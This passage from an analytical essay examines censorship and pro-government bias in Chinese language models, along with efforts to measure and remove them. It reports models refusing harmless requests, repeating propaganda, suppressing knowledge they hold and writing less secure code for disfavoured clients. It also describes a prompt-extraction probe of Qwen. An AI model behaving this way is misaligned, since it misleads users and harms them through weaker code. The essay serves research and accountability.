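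*R1dacted* (2025) looked for censorship that remains when R1 runs locally. According to a summary in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's output. A developer in another country who built on one of those smaller models could inherit Chinese censorship without ever using R1.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of pairs of models to find patterns that only one model in each pair had. In versions of both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, it found a pattern that the researchers call a "Chinese government alignment" feature. They wrote 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, to measure how this feature affects the models' answers.

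Qwen seems to be censored both in the model itself and in the service that runs it. According to the anoni.net article, the research project SpeechMap found in May 2025 that the downloadable Qwen3 models broadly censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, also in English, and inconsistently in Finnish. The commercial version, Qwen-Max, returned many additional errors, which SpeechMap attributed to another filter at the service.

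### How censored are the answers?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers in about 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.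 DeepSeek even refused a harmless request for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, so some of the refusals may have come from filters that a downloaded model would not include. Most of the models they tested also date from 2023.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated newer models from DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards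 institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, but its results agree with independent researchers' findings.

That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly the same share as the most censored DeepSeek model's. Its answers in English agreed with only 7 percent, and those in Spanish and Arabic with very few.

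We can roughly estimate spillover from these figures by treating Chinese as the language of the regulated market and English as the language of everyone else. Suppose that without Chinese rules, Kimi would have agreed with 2 percent of the talking points in either language. The rules then account for 24 percentage points in Chinese and 5 in English, a spillover ratio of about 0.2. That is close to the ratio for new words in Texas and California textbooks. For a Chinese speaker in Singapore, however, the ratio is 1, because the same file gives the same answers there as in Shanghai.

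CAISI reported no censorship score when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, so the evidence on the latest models comes from companies. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in October 2026. The models included Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model refused often, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did and were more likely to endorse the Chinese government's position. We would expect this if developers trained their models for a test that penalizes unnecessary refusals, though Vals AI did not examine the cause.

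There were exceptions. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, the model began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations and human rights groups. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published results for 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time. Otherwise, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

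These percentages are much higher than CAISI's because the tests measure different things. A model can give an unbalanced answer without agreeing with a particular talking point. Refusal rates alone can also mislead. Willison (2024) relayed a test in which Qwen 2 refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, but some of the Chinese answers were nationalist lectures.

Chinese government framing can also appear when users haven't asked about politics. Ozerov reports that in some routine tasks, models including OpenAI's latest image model inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

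### Could censored text explain the answers?

An American model repeats such terms, which suggests another explanation. Chinese writers and editors have worked under censorship for decades, so Chinese training text includes little about protests and a great deal of state media. A model trained on that text could repeat the government's views even if no regulator had ever tested it.

Chinese models clearly carry some of their home market's censorship abroad. Fortune (2026) reports on a Nature paper in which researchers studying Chinese state media's influence identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of text that developers use to train models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, give answers more favorable to China in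 Chinese than in English, though the difference is much larger for Chinese models.

But censored training text can't explain all of the difference. If it did, Chinese and American models trained on similar Chinese text should respond similarly to the same questions in Chinese. In Pan and Xu's study, GPT-4o refused none of the questions in Chinese, while DeepSeek refused more than a third. The models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

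Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the questions that Chinese censors tolerate, such as those about ordinary regulations. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often and came closer to the American ones. A general weakness in the Chinese models, or a different idea of what customers want, should have affected these answers too.

The timing of the releases is weak evidence for the same conclusion. ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the four Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures took effect. But it came from a university, which may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu stress that their study compares models at one point in time and does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

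In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers tried to get Qwen to reveal its instructions. They asked it about China's international reputation and forced its reasoning to begin with a sentence about remembering its fine-tuning. Qwen then wrote that it had to follow guidelines calling for a positive answer, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). I would treat this as a clue at most, because a model can easily invent guidelines when its reasoning begins by assuming they exist.

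The two explanations also overlap, because Chinese rules cover the training text. Under the national standard, developers may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, and they have to filter the text from the sources they do use. A draft of a related standard defined safety to include censoring criticism of party rule, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Chinese regulators reported in 2025 that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign.

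Qwen may omit something because Alibaba filtered it out of the training text or because Alibaba later trained the model not to say it. The cause makes little practical difference to people outside China, but it matters more for how easily they can repair the model. If Alibaba removed all mention of an event from the training text, there is no knowledge of it to recover. If the model learned about the event and was later trained to avoid it, someone else may be able to undo that training.

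### Removing the censorship

Several companies have tried to remove the censorship. On October 31, 2026, Interpretic AI released an altered version of Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable Qwen model. According to the anoni.net article, the company tested both versions in Chinese on Pan and Xu's questions, 113 of which it counted as sensitive. Another AI model judged that the original gave censored answers to 98 of those 113 questions (86.7 percent), compared with 4 (3.5 percent) for the altered version.

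Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit". If the edit was narrow, it can't have taught the model the history of modern China, so the model must have already learned much about these subjects. This is some of the best evidence that developers suppress knowledge their models have, in addition to limiting the training data. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and it didn't name the judging model or publish a paper.

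Hirundo, which repairs open-weight models for other organizations, further trained Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, to unlearn the behavior. On the company's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent.

Hirundo had also looked for political effects in the code. It asked the original model to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only one sentence about the client. When the client was an American defense contractor, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the resulting apps, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese defense contractor. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, as did about a third of those for a neutral client.

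Chinese rules don't require any of this, and Hirundo can't tell whether anyone intended it. It may be a side effect of political training, like the broad changes other researchers have produced with narrow fine-tuning. It may also be specific to this task, which showed the clearest gap of the 11 Hirundo tried. After the extra training, the three main differences were no longer statistically significant, but one other comparison still showed a gap for the American contractor.

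Nobody outside the two companies had replicated these results by November 1, and both companies publish the repaired models they measured. Vals AI's independent test partly supports the results. Some altered versions of Qwen leaned less toward the Chinese government, but the original model's views could still appear.

Users can also reduce a model's lean toward China without retraining it. In Vals AI's test, Chinese models generally gave answers less favorable to China when told that a company in the United States was using them. Running the models inside software for coding agents usually had the same effect.

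A repaired version is separate from the original, and someone other than the developer paid for it. Once it is online, anyone can download it at almost no cost. But the original remains the default, so users have to know about the problem and care enough to look for a solution.

### How much do people outside China use these models?

Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Alibaba had released over 460 open models, and other developers had built more than 300,000 new ones from them. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the download figure to the download site Hugging Face and says it covers six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads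 in the same period, and Meta's had 227 million.

Download counts are a poor measure of use abroad, because a program can fetch the same model thousands of times and the total includes downloads within China. The number of models built on Qwen is more informative. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen was the base for 39 percent of all fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Airbnb and Uber also use Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Some Chinese models spread less widely. In their first months, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1.

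The title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the market well. Most companies that download a model want it to write code, translate or answer customers' questions, and will rarely ask it about Tiananmen Square. Some may dislike the censorship but care more about the price. In the earlier worked example's terms, k appears to be very small.

### Why a law does more than a purchase

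China's government has the usual advantages that a regulator has over a buyer. Alibaba also can't withdraw from China the way Holt withdrew its health book from Texas, because Alibaba's headquarters, staff and much of its business are there.

The government can also influence versions that its rules don't formally cover. Interpretic's edit suggests that a separate uncensored model would be cheap to make, yet no major Chinese developer seems to have released one for foreigners. People in mainland China could download it too, and officials might hold that against the company. Developers also depend on the government's goodwill to keep releasing open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open-source AI and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance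 the two. A developer that wants to keep publishing its models therefore has good reason not to antagonize officials.

An American agency that buys Claude or ChatGPT has much less power over the developer than China has over its own developers. Even the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from Pentagon contractors partly failed in court, and Anthropic did not give way. If China's demands produce a spillover ratio of only about 0.2 in English, I expect an ordinary purchase to produce less, at least for values that other customers can easily notice.

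The people who download Qwen pay Alibaba nothing. If half of them stopped using it because of the censorship, Alibaba would lose little money directly, though it might lose some cloud customers and damage its reputation. So it has almost no financial reason to make them a separate version, even a cheap one. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, earn most of their revenue from customers other than the government, and those customers can switch to another provider.
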